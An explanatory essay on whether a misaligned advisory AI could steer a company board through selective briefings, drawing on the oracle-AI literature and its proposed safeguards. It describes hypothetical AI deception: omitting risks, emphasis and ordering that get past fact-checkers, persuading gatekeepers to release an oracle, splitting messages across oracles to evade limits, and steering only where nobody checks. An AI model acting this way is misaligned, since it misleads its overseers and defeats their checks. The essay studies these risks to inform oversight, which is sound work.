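# Whether a misaligned advisory AI could steer its overseers through its advice

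## What an advisory AI is and what it would mean for it to steer

An advisory AI is an AI system that affects the world only through what people do after reading its output. It answers questions, makes recommendations and summarises documents, but does not move money or run machinery. The philosophical literature has an older name for an AI that only answers questions, "oracle", which LessWrong, a forum and wiki, credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle is attractive as a safety measure because people can use a very capable system while taking every action themselves. However, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded in *Thinking inside the box* that even this limited kind of AI could still be dangerous.

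Suppose an advisory AI had aims that conflict with those of the people it serves. It could not act on those aims directly, but could it still advance them through what it recommends, emphasizes and leaves out?

People already give AI systems work where steering would matter. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), a *Fortune* feature, describes company directors who use AI to summarise long papers and answer their questions. Directors are finding that AI can summarise a 200-page board pack in seconds, according to *Faster, Smarter, Safer?* (2026), guidance for boards from the law firm Lewis Silkin. Adoption is still early, as Mondaq's *Governing the Board’s Own Use of AI* notes, but a boardroom is a realistic example.

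### The board and its ten findings

Take an invented company whose board must approve or reject a new chemical plant beside a river. The file runs to several hundred pages of surveys, contracts and forecasts. An AI has read all of it, has picked out ten findings that bear on the decision, and now writes the two-page briefing that the directors will read the night before they vote. The findings are these:

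1. Demand for the plant's product has grown by about 6% a year for ten years.
2. Two customers have signed letters of intent for 40% of the output.
3. The site has road and rail links.
4. The town council supports the plant, which would employ 300 people.
5. Three plants of the same design have run elsewhere for years without a serious fault.
6. The forecast return is 11% a year, and the board's minimum is 9%.
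7. The forecast assumes today's power price. If power cost a fifth more, the return would fall to 7%.
8. The site has flooded twice in thirty years.
9. A competitor will open a similar plant a year earlier.
10. The permit to draw river water expires in six years, and the regulator has refused to renew two others on the same river.

Six of these speak for the plant and four against, but the four are heavy. Assume that a board with all ten clearly before it would vote to reject. Assume also that approval would serve some end that the AI has and the directors do not share. (What end, and how an AI might come to have one, can wait.)

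The AI here is the adviser, and the directors are its overseers, the people who receive the advice, may check it, and decide. The vote is a decision point, a step at which a person must approve before anything happens. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) explains that Australian law protects this decision point, because a director's duty of care is personal and the director cannot delegate it to a tool. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, however, gave an AI called SKAI a seat on its board with voting rights, Birchall reports, and the country's financial regulator considers the appointment illegal. A system with a vote is not an adviser under this definition, because its output counts toward the result without passing through anyone's judgment.

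An AI is misaligned if its aims conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. It steers if it chooses its advice to move a decision toward an end the overseer does not share. An adviser that chooses its words carefully so that directors understand a flood risk is doing its job rather than steering, because the directors want to understand the risk too.

The capability gap is how much better the adviser is than the overseer at the matter in question. It differs from one finding to the next. Any director can understand that a site has flooded twice, but most would have to take somebody's word on whether three plants of the same design are good evidence about this one, which has different river water and a different feedstock.

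### Five ways to tilt the vote

The crudest way for the AI to steer the directors is to make a false statement, such as writing that the site has never flooded. A fact-checker who compares each sentence of the briefing with the file will find the two floods in the site survey. This is also the riskiest method for an adviser with something to hide, because one proven falsehood gives the directors a reason to distrust the other nine findings.

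An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. Suppose the AI reports nine findings and leaves out the floods. Every sentence in the briefing is true, so the fact-checker passes it. To find the gap, someone has to read the several hundred pages in the file and check whether the briefing leaves out anything important, which is the work the board gave to the AI in the first place. Leaving things out is also not suspicious in itself, since a two-page briefing must omit nearly everything. People who write board papers leave things out too. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth writes that information "does not flow to the board in raw form", because managers select and interpret it on the way.

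The AI could also report all ten findings accurately and still tilt the vote through emphasis and order. It could put the 11% return in the opening line and mention the floods only in an appendix, in a sentence about drainage. Whether this works depends on how directors read. In a 2026 judgment on the Australian casino company Star Entertainment, Justice Michael Lee described board packs so long that directors read what looks central, scan the rest and "assume anything truly alarming would have been highlighted", according to the paraphrase in *AI and board reporting* by the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD).

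The Star case, which involved no AI, shows that a board can miss information in its own papers when it is poorly placed or understated. ASIC, the corporate regulator, sued over the handling of money-laundering and crime risks at one of Star's casinos. The court found that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer had breached their duties, but it dismissed the case against seven non-executive directors. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, the board's papers contained some of the relevant information, but it was sometimes deep in an appendix or understated in the chief executive's reports. The directors could rely on their executives to raise serious risks, and they had been given no reason to stop. The case does not establish that anyone arranged the papers to influence the board.

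A director who can use a tool to question the file directly depends less on how managers present the material, as Mondaq argues, but then depends on how the tool presents it.

The fourth method is to leave out an option. The AI tells the board that it can approve the plant, or abandon the project and write off the $20 million already spent. It describes both options accurately but does not mention that the board could send the proposal back and ask what it would cost to build on higher ground. A fact-checker who confirms everything in the briefing will not find the missing option there, and it may not be in the file either. Only a director who knows the business well enough to think of that option unprompted would catch the omission.

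Finally, the AI can make a persuasive case for approval. Persuasion is changing a belief or choice through communication, whether by sound or unsound means. The AI might turn the competitor's earlier opening, which counts against the plant, into a reason for haste by arguing that every month of delay gives the competitor more of the market. The fact is correct, but whether it supports the conclusion is a matter of judgment, and the directors' judgment on this becomes less reliable as the capability gap widens. If the AI knows that the chair worries about local jobs, it can lead with the 300 jobs.

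Honest advisers also argue, and a board would be badly served by one that never did, so argument alone is not a sign of steering. One way to limit persuasion is to design advisers that argue less. *Self++* (2026), a design proposal for AI assistants in extended reality, has the adviser supply evidence, alternatives and likely consequences instead of a single best answer, so that it does not become "a persuader that steers outcomes". This would leave less room for a persuasive case, but it would not prevent the other methods of steering, because someone or something still has to choose which evidence and alternatives to show.

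So the fact-checker reliably catches false statements, including false premises in a persuasive case, but misses omission, emphasis, order and a narrow set of options. Omission, emphasis and order make up what is usually called selective advice, which can sway a decision even when every statement in it is true.

### What does not count as steering

An AI adviser can mislead a board without pursuing any goal. Current systems fabricate information and give misleading medical advice, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) describes a case before an Australian court in 2026 in which two directors of a private company had asked ChatGPT how to remove a third shareholder, and it cited a clause of the company's constitution that did not exist. Anyone with a copy of the constitution could have caught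 the error.

Omissions are harder to classify as mistakes or steering. Mondaq's *Countdown To Data Privacy Day 2026* warns that AI tools that summarise board meetings can drop important details by mistake, so a briefing that leaves out the floods does not by itself prove steering. Over fifty briefings, one would expect mistakes to fall on both sides of the question and steering to favour one side. But even a consistent lean could have an innocent explanation, because a system trained on a lot of cheerful corporate prose may write cheerfully about everything.

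These cases differ in whether the advice depends on the effect it will have. Suppose the directors tell the AI, before it writes, that an insurer will cover all flood damage, so floods no longer matter to the vote. The cheerful system would still leave the floods out, but a system that was leaving them out to win approval would no longer have a reason to do so.

Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, also differs from steering. A sycophantic system tells users what they would like to hear. If the chair has championed the plant for years, it will write a glowing briefing, and the board may well approve a bad plant because of it. The same system would write a gloomy briefing for a chair who loathed the plant, because its only aim is to please whoever is asking. In the shareholder case, ChatGPT also framed the unwanted man as an underperforming employee. That looks more like flattery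 than like ChatGPT pursuing a purpose of its own, though one exchange isn't enough to be sure. A system with other aims might flatter users to win their trust, and then the flattery would be part of the steering.

An adviser can also be flattering and trusted without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after discussing it with an AI chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. They rated the AI advisers as more sycophantic, rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups. A donation decision is very different from a vote on a chemical plant, but the result suggests that people's opinion of an adviser is not a reliable measure of its influence.

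The last case to set aside is a person who uses an AI to persuade other people. If the manager who wants to run the plant tells the AI to write whatever will get it approved, the directors face the same slanted briefing, but the aim behind it is the manager's. Official risk lists separate this kind of manipulation from loss of control over an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, and possible loss of control under malfunctions, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The European Union's code of practice for AI providers also lists harmful manipulation and loss of control separately among the four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A misaligned adviser that steers would belong partly under each heading, because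 it would use manipulation to pursue an aim that nobody gave it.

### Two positions and three questions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful optimisation process that does not share human values is something to fear "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'". People ask such a system for advice because it is more capable than they are, and then they act on the advice. On this view, the directors' vote protects the company less and less as the capability gap widens, because they are judging the plant with material the adviser supplied.

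Others see a much larger gap between giving advice and having control. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI can grow far more capable without acquiring power, and that people and institutions can keep control. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They have little confidence in requiring a human to approve every step, because they expect this either to become a formality or to lose out to less careful competitors. They rely instead on a wider set of safeguards, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

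The disagreement is easier to examine in three parts. The first is whether a system would want to steer. Here, a system "wants" to steer if its advice varies with the expected effect on the vote, in the way the insurance example would expose, and varies toward an end the directors do not share. It need not have any inner experience. It does need such an end, some understanding of how directors will react to a briefing, and a tendency to use that understanding to pursue the end.

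To steer the board, the AI must also be able to change its decision. Directors have their own opinions, experience and other sources, and a briefing that takes a director from nearly certain to fairly certain that the plant is a bad idea is unlikely to change that director's vote. The tilt has to switch enough votes from rejection to approval, which could be just one if the decision is close.

Someone might notice the omission before the vote, by checking the briefing, or afterwards, when the river floods. But a flood would be weak evidence of steering, because good advice can also have bad outcomes, and a single flood shows little about why the briefing left floods out.

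Evidence on one of these questions often depends on an assumed answer to another. In *Under the Influence* (2026), an experiment on vigilance in AI agents, one language model advised another through a series of tasks such as online shopping and merging code. The adviser knew the best choice at every step, had an objective that it kept from the agent, and could act only through its messages, so it fits the definition above. In some runs its objective was to lead the agent away from the best choice. But the researchers wrote that objective into its instructions, so the experiment can show only how well an agent resists bad advice, not whether a model would give it unprompted. The advice also went to another AI rather than to a board.

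The worry comes true in a given setting only if the AI wants to steer, its advice can change the decision, and nobody notices. These conditions affect each other, so multiplying three separate probability estimates would be wrong. A system that can predict how directors will react can probably also predict what they will check, and it may steer only where it expects nobody to look.

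## The argument that answers alone can steer events

The case for worrying about an AI that only answers questions is older than any AI capable enough to test it on, and its first authors assumed a very capable one. *Thinking inside the box* dealt with a machine much more intelligent than its operators. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, puts the machine in a Faraday cage in a concrete bunker, with explosives around it and a gatekeeper ready to set them off. None of this limits what an answer can do to the person who reads it. The machine could promise its gatekeeper a world without poverty or disease, play one institution against another, or hand over the design for a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. It could also make itself so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. (Yudkowsky had already tried the idea out in role-plays, in which a person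 playing the AI sometimes talked the gatekeeper round.)

Most of these stories end with the machine's escape. An adviser that wants a chemical plant built doesn't need to escape from anything, only to get a majority on the board. But the reasoning is the same in both cases, and it rests on four premises:

1. The system prefers some outcomes in the world to others, beyond answering well.
2. It can predict what people will do with an answer.
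3. The people who asked would accept any of several answers, so it has room to choose.
4. The overseers act on answers that they cannot fully check.

If all four hold, the system can choose, from the answers its overseers would accept, the one it expects to bring about the outcome it prefers.

That gives the adviser some influence over events, but the argument doesn't establish how much. It applies equally to an adviser that could change one vote in a thousand and to one that could change them all. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, admit that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers, so they assume the worst case, in which at least one of the machine's possible outputs will get it released. This is a sensible way to test a safety design, because a design that works in the worst case should work in milder ones too. But it isn't evidence about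 real advisers, because it assumes from the start that the machine can manipulate people through its answers.

A system could come to care about what people do even if nobody intended it to. This supports the premise about preferences, which looks like the weakest of the four because nobody would deliberately build an adviser that cared about chemical plants. For example, developers might train a system to maximise its accuracy over all the questions people will ever ask it. It would then score better if people gave it more computing power or asked it easier questions. An answer that led them to do either would raise its later scores, even if that answer were slightly less accurate than another.

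Yudkowsky made a more general argument, quoted at length in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose what to learn, what to ignore and which of countless possible answers to output. People overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything.

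This is a good reason to expect a capable oracle to search hard for answers, but a weaker reason to expect it to care what happens afterward. A chess program searches hard for good moves without having preferences about anything outside the game. For an oracle to care about later events, its training would have to tie its choice of answer to those events, as the reward for lifetime accuracy would.

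### How much room an answer leaves

Information theory measures freedom of choice in bits. A free choice between two options is one bit, and a free choice among N options is log₂ N bits. A choice among 1,000 acceptable answers is therefore about 10 bits. Over 100 such questions there are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible sequences of answers, so the total is about 1,000 bits.

A written briefing can easily have a thousand acceptable answers. If the AI in the boardroom example has space for six of its ten findings, it can choose them in 210 ways and put each choice in 720 different orders. That makes 151,200 possible briefings, without counting differences in wording. Even if only one in 150 of these seemed normal to the directors, about 1,000 would remain.

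Bits measure how much a chooser can specify, not how much the choice matters, so these figures are easy to misread. A hundred ordinary-looking answers carrying a thousand bits could in principle hide a message of about 125 characters for someone who knew the code. That matters if the danger is hidden instructions, but the directors aren't decoding anything. Whether to mention the floods in the briefing is a single bit, and leaving them out may decide the vote. The other 999 bits would help the adviser only if they gave it other ways to change what people do.

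The amount of room also depends on how much the overseers know. Suppose the adviser can give a probability to three decimal places, so it has about 1,000 numbers to choose from. Overseers who know nothing about the subject might accept almost any of them, which leaves the adviser up to about 10 bits of room. If they know enough to reject any number more than 0.01 from the truth, only about 20 remain, and the room shrinks to a little over 4 bits.

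Some questions leave an oracle no room to steer its users. A request for the two prime factors of a large number has one right answer, which anyone can check by multiplying, so even an oracle with terrible aims would be safe to use for it. According to the reading guide, Bostrom's book allows that an oracle whose goals differ from its users' might still be useful. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, suggest making oracles for mathematics more dependable by connecting them to theorem provers, programs that check each step of a proof against fixed axioms. They also warn that answers that are hard to verify could let a system carry out an intricate plan without its user noticing.

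Unfortunately, most questions with checkable answers are not the ones people most want advice on. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, says it might be possible to build a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. Such a system would not help much with the plant, and the entry says its contributors can't see how to use it to save the world.

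### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

The best-known criticism of the idea that such a system must have preferences is in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012). Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote it to explain why he would not recommend the institute, where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections was that its researchers had ignored the difference between an agent and a tool.

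His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The program plans routes far better than the driver does, but deceiving the driver would serve no purpose, because the program doesn't optimize for anything that depends on which road the driver takes.

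Karnofsky described agents and tools as programs that both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent's instructions then tell it to carry out that action, while a tool's tell it to give the user a summary of the action, its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and that an extremely capable AI could work the same way. If the tool needed more data, it could tell the user and let people collect it. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He complained that *Thinking inside the box* assumed that an oracle was an agent trapped in a box.

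This would be an improvement in the plant example. If the tool listed its runners-up, the directors would see that they could send the plan back to have the plant costed on higher ground. Karnofsky's proposal also weakens the premise that overseers cannot check the advice, because the tool shows its reasoning and alternatives along with its conclusion.

Yudkowsky replied within a few months, and his main point was that most of the difficulty lies in the summarising. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. No person can read that, so a program has to choose what to tell the player. To choose well, it needs a model of the player and a way to score possible explanations by what the player will believe after reading them. A tool that explains itself well therefore already predicts how its readers will react. Yudkowsky also argued that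 people still could not check some answers, such as a claim that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer.

He also warned that a scoring rule could sound harmless in English and still go wrong. For example, a briefing might be scored by how accurately the directors can forecast the results of their decision after reading it. The results of not building a plant are much easier to forecast than those of building one, so a system that maximised this score would have a reason to talk the board out of building anything.

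Yudkowsky makes a strong case that a useful tool would predict its readers and that they would often have to take its word. He does less to show that it would prefer an outcome. A program could model the directors to inform them without trying to get the plant approved. But a program that did try to get it approved would share nearly all the same machinery, and would differ only in scoring explanations by the directors' votes instead of by the accuracy of their beliefs. So a small mistake in the scoring could make a program meant to inform the directors manipulate them instead.

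Bostrom's *Superintelligence* takes a middle position. According to the reading guide, it treats oracles as one "caste" of AI, alongside genies (which carry out a command and then wait for the next), sovereigns (which pursue long-range aims on their own) and tools. It allows that an oracle could be either a tool or an agent that can act only by answering. Each caste could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle can supply the blueprints for anything a genie would build. The book also argues, against Karnofsky, that an explicitly agent-like structure can make a system more predictable and transparent, since designers who write a goal down in one place at least know where to look for it.

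The guide also raises a difficulty with any AI that describes the consequences of a plan before people approve it. No description can include everything, so the AI must choose which details to mention. The description helps if the AI is unsure whether some detail would bother people, but it does little good if the AI is wrong about what they care about and doesn't know it. A misaligned AI that does know what they care about can choose details that keep them from objecting.

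Karnofsky's argument also depends on a condition he states himself, that the programmers can separate the calculating step from the step that follows. With a language model, they can do half of this. They can give it no tools, so that it produces only text, but they did not write its calculating step. They trained a network with billions of adjustable numbers until its answers were good, and they can't inspect the network to confirm that it scores options only by the parameter they had in mind. Karnofsky described a system that would be safe to consult, but people have to find out by experiment whether a trained model is such a system.

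### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

If developers can't rule out a preference by inspection, they could try to set up the rewards so that steering never increases the AI's reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" is one such design. It answers every question, but occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

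In symbols, someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as the plant's percentage return, and the oracle answers with a number o. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets its highest expected score by reporting the value that it really expects. One such rule is −(F − o)². The expected score under this rule equals minus the variance of F, minus the squared distance between o and the average of F. The oracle can't do anything about the variance, so it does best by setting o to the average.

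Because of the factor I, the oracle gets a reward only when its answer is erased, so it does best by reporting the average of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. In that world the answer can't influence F. The oracle may still be able to predict exactly how the directors would react to a misleading number, but their reaction wouldn't increase its reward.

Suppose the honest forecast for the plant is a return of 8%, below the board's minimum of 9%, and the oracle could win approval by saying 11%. It says 8%, because the false forecast would lose it (11 − 8)², or 9 points, if there is an erasure. If there isn't, it gets zero whatever the board does.

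The design has practical limits, several of which Armstrong and O'Rourke set out. The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate. After an erasure, someone must also make sure the correct answer becomes known. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must then test the treatment. The board would have to build some plants without reading the forecast, just to find out what they earned. No one may respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first could anticipate this, and its answer would then depend on people reading the second oracle's answer.

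A more basic limit is that the proof covers only a machine whose sole aim is the reward. If erasures happen 1% of the time, the expected penalty for the false forecast of 11% is 1% of 9 points, or 0.09 points. If approval of the plant is also worth just one point to the machine, it will lie, because 99% of the time the board reads its answer and approves the plant. Developers could raise the erasure rate to 50%, making the expected penalty 4.5 points, but the board would then lose half its forecasts. The penalty also deters only a system that aims for a high score. A system that had picked up some other aim in training might behave well while the scoring continued and have no reason to once it stopped.

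The rule also works best for numbers. Armstrong and O'Rourke extend it to several questions at once and to questions such as "which outcome is most likely, and how likely is it?" But nobody has a scoring rule that reliably lowers the score of a two-page briefing for failing to mention a flood. If two briefings would score equally well, the reward gives the oracle no reason to choose the more balanced one.

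### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the oracle's answers without changing its motives. The oracle must choose from a list of answers that the overseers have written and believe to be harmless. It may still have a motive to send the message that would get it released, but it cannot do so because the list does not include that message.

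For a list of companies and the question of which company's shares will do best next week, they suggest the reward

R(o) = (L − r) / (L − 1),

where L is the number of companies on the list and r is the rank that the chosen company's shares achieve. With 32 companies, the oracle earns 1 if its choice comes first, 30/31 if it comes second and 0 if it comes last. Each question has to be a complete episode, so that the oracle gains nothing from what happens after its reward arrives. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe one at a time and dangerous together.

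The same thing could happen with two oracles. Suppose the overseers are sure that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each oracle would have 32 permitted outputs, but together they could produce any of 1,024 combinations, and nobody has checked that all of them are safe. This is not a problem if the overseers can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. But if they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could contribute half of a message that gets both oracles released.

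Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the short list of permitted answers to protect against elaborate messages, and it does that well, but it gives poor protection against a bad recommendation. If the directors ask whether they should build the plant and permit only "yes" or "no", an oracle whose aims favor the plant can answer "yes", and that one bit is enough to recommend it. The reward might discourage this if the oracle aimed to be right, but an oracle with other aims would weigh the reward against them, as with the false forecast.

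The list still limits such an oracle, because it can't argue for its answers. The directors might rightly hesitate to spend a fortune on a bare "yes". But if they ask for reasons so that they can check the answer, they restore the freedom to argue that the list removed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider questions whose answers are hard to judge afterwards, such as which of several research projects to fund. They suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. They allow the judgment of "better" to be entirely subjective. That makes the method flexible, but the oracle could also earn its reward by choosing a project that impresses the judges rather than one that succeeds.

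### Resetting the adviser, and removing the agent

Another precaution is to reset the oracle after every question, so that it remembers nothing. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends this as a way to stop certain long-term plans from forming, and Sarma and Hay list it as a defence against a system that manipulates people over a series of answers. A system with no memory would find it hard, for instance, to build up trust with good advice and exploit it later.

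Resetting does not remove an aim that the system acquired in training. Each fresh copy would start with the same aim and could favour the plant whenever a question about it came up. In the earlier arithmetic, resetting turns one joint choice of 1,000 bits into 100 separate choices of 10 bits. That makes a plan with many coordinated steps much harder, but the copies could all favour the plant without communicating, because they would reason alike. People could also restore some of the memory by pasting earlier answers into their questions.

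The companion paper suggests that overseers pick some of the oracle's answers at random after it has given them, and test those exhaustively. If 1,000 such answers all turn out to be good, the overseers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all its answers are bad. The oracle can't behave well only on the test questions, because nobody has chosen them yet when it answers. But this works only for questions that people could have answered themselves, given enough time, and the testers have to look for omissions as well as errors. An adviser that steered only on its few most important answers could also keep its share of bad answers under 0.3%.

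In 2025, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would answer questions without being an agent. It would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would explicitly track their uncertainty. The proposal adapts Karnofsky's idea to trained systems, and it too denies that the system needs to prefer anything. It could also leave less room for a hidden preference to affect the answers, because each question has only one correct probability if the system really reports what follows from its theories and data.

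This may not settle the matter, for at least three reasons. A real system could only approximate the right probability, and if the overseers can't compute it themselves, they can't easily tell whether an error is accidental or serves the system's goals. People could also turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and then doing it. Finally, some questions have more than one correct probability, because the answer changes what it describes.

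### Predictions that make themselves true

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small example of a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. They trained a simple neural network, as a counterfactual oracle, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. If the public saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. For example, when the public saw a prediction of 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 7.8.

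The network learned to predict the unread profits almost perfectly, but its published predictions stayed wrong because they described a world in which nobody had read them. An ordinary predictor is rewarded for accuracy when people do read its answer, so for the same company it would predict 10.5. That prediction would be correct, but only because the predictor made it, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

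In this example there is just one such number for each company, so the predictor still has no choice. A bank run can give it one. For example, a bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each, but it has lent out most of the money and can repay only 30 of them this week. Five need their money this week regardless. The other 95 will all try to withdraw theirs if they think the bank has more than a 10% chance of failing, and will otherwise leave it there.

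A trusted predictor now publishes the chance that the bank will fail this week. If the forecast is 1%, only the five withdraw and the bank survives. If it is 99%, everyone rushes to withdraw and the bank fails. Either forecast comes true, and under the scoring rule −(F − o)², with F as the forecast and o as 1 for failure and 0 for survival, either scores an almost perfect −0.0001. A cautious forecast of 50% would also cause a run but score much worse, at −0.25.

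Both outcomes are stable, because a slightly different forecast leads to the same result. The bank also survives after a forecast of 3% and fails after one of 95%. If a predictor that learns from a series of such banks happens to start with a forecast of 5%, the bank will survive and the predictor's later forecasts will move toward 0%. If it happens to start at 30%, the bank will fail and later forecasts will move toward 100%. Whether banks fail then depends on an accident of the predictor's early training, even though the predictor has no aim beyond accuracy.

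Advice can therefore determine events even when the premise about preferences is false. This isn't steering as the boardroom example defined it, because the predictor isn't trying to bring about any end. But a system that does have a preference can steer more easily here, because it doesn't have to give up any accuracy to get the outcome it wants, as a misaligned adviser did in most of the earlier examples. An auditor who compared its forecasts with events would find an excellent record whichever outcome it chose.

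Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend keeping a low-bandwidth oracle away from such questions. It is best suited to questions where publishing the answer doesn't change what the best answer is, and least suited to those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. A counterfactual oracle would not choose between the two outcomes, because it would report what the depositors would do if it had said nothing. But if a rumour would have caused a run anyway, the oracle would truthfully predict a failure, and publishing that prediction would bring the run forward. This would happen even though a forecast of 1% would have calmed the depositors and also come true.

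Someone has to choose between the two forecasts. A bank supervisor who understands the problem could ask the predictor for every forecast that would come true if published. People would then make the choice, provided the predictor listed all the forecasts.

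## The argument that human decision points limit an adviser

In both the bank and boardroom examples, nothing happens until people act on what they have read. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this matters far more than the arguments about oracles suggest. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) starts by distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do when asked, from power, which is the ability to change the world. They argue that a system has only as much power as people's arrangements allow.

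Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems power, and powerful systems then act against human interests. They say people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first step and therefore work on giving powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would rather prevent this from giving AI systems power, by controlling how people deploy AI.

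An advisory AI has no means of acting, so it takes the policy of withholding those means about as far as it can go. If it could still steer a board, that policy would not be enough to keep a capable system from gaining power.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI can't remove such a limit by improving its own design. As the words in brackets imply, these limits are partly a fact about today's institutions and partly something that people have to maintain.

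In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace made a related argument that humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to accumulated knowledge and cooperation, so a very intelligent machine would not automatically get its way. She also pointed out that the usual argument for AI catastrophe seems to imply that corporations should have taken over the world, since they can do things no single person can and their aims differ from the public's. They have not. This is a good reason to doubt that a clever adviser would end up running everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could get a chemical plant approved, since corporations regularly win such approvals.

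The guide also concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that makes better AI systems. Narayanan (2026) repeats this caveat in the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), he calls that the biggest disagreement between the two camps.

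An adviser would face four limits: it has no authority, events can show that its advice was wrong, large decisions are slow and often reversible, and people can ask somebody else. All four would matter less if a capable AI could talk people into following its advice.

### The prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a misaligned advisory AI could not steer its overseers through its advice. In the original essay, they write that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people who work in teams and use simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They think machines lack the overwhelming advantage in these tasks that speed of calculation gives them in chess, because much of the error in forecasting and persuasion is unavoidable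 and people already perform close to the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor include self-interest in their prediction because many tests of persuasion leave it out. In one evaluation of language models, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do without being persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such results show whether an AI could talk someone into something dangerous. They also say that their prediction is not fully precise, because they have not decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. Limited patience may matter more when people consult an adviser every day.

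In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are vigilant listeners, which is a reason to expect them to resist an adviser's attempts to steer them. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, evaluate the arguments, and look for signs that the speaker is competent and well-meaning. When these checks leave them unsure, they tend to keep their own opinion, so most propaganda and advertising changes few minds. On his account, people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. The guide adds that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised.

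But vigilance only helps when there is a claim to check. A director who reads that the site has never flooded may remember a flood, but if the briefing leaves floods out, the director has no claim to doubt. When the adviser is much more capable than the directors, they also have few beliefs of their own to compare with the briefing. They have to rely more on their impression of the adviser, which will be favourable after fifty good briefings.

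Even if the prediction is true, an AI could still steer a board. Fraudsters and lobbyists earn a living by getting people to act against their own interests, and an AI only as good at this as they are would be consistent with the prediction. The directors in the plant example also never knowingly act against their interests, because they vote for what looks like a good investment. Selective advice doesn't have to overcome "self-interest" if the term means what people believe is good for them. If it means what really is good for them, a very capable AI would have a large advantage because it would be better informed than the people it advises.

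Alexander disputes that people are near a ceiling. He argues that evolution never pushed humans towards the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so there is no reason to think they reached it. The guide answers that human ability depends on tools as well as biology. People will use AI too, so better AI improves both sides of the comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that this makes the claim true by definition, because every improvement in AI then also counts as an improvement in human ability. This objection is especially strong here because the AI that helps the directors may be the same one they need protection from.

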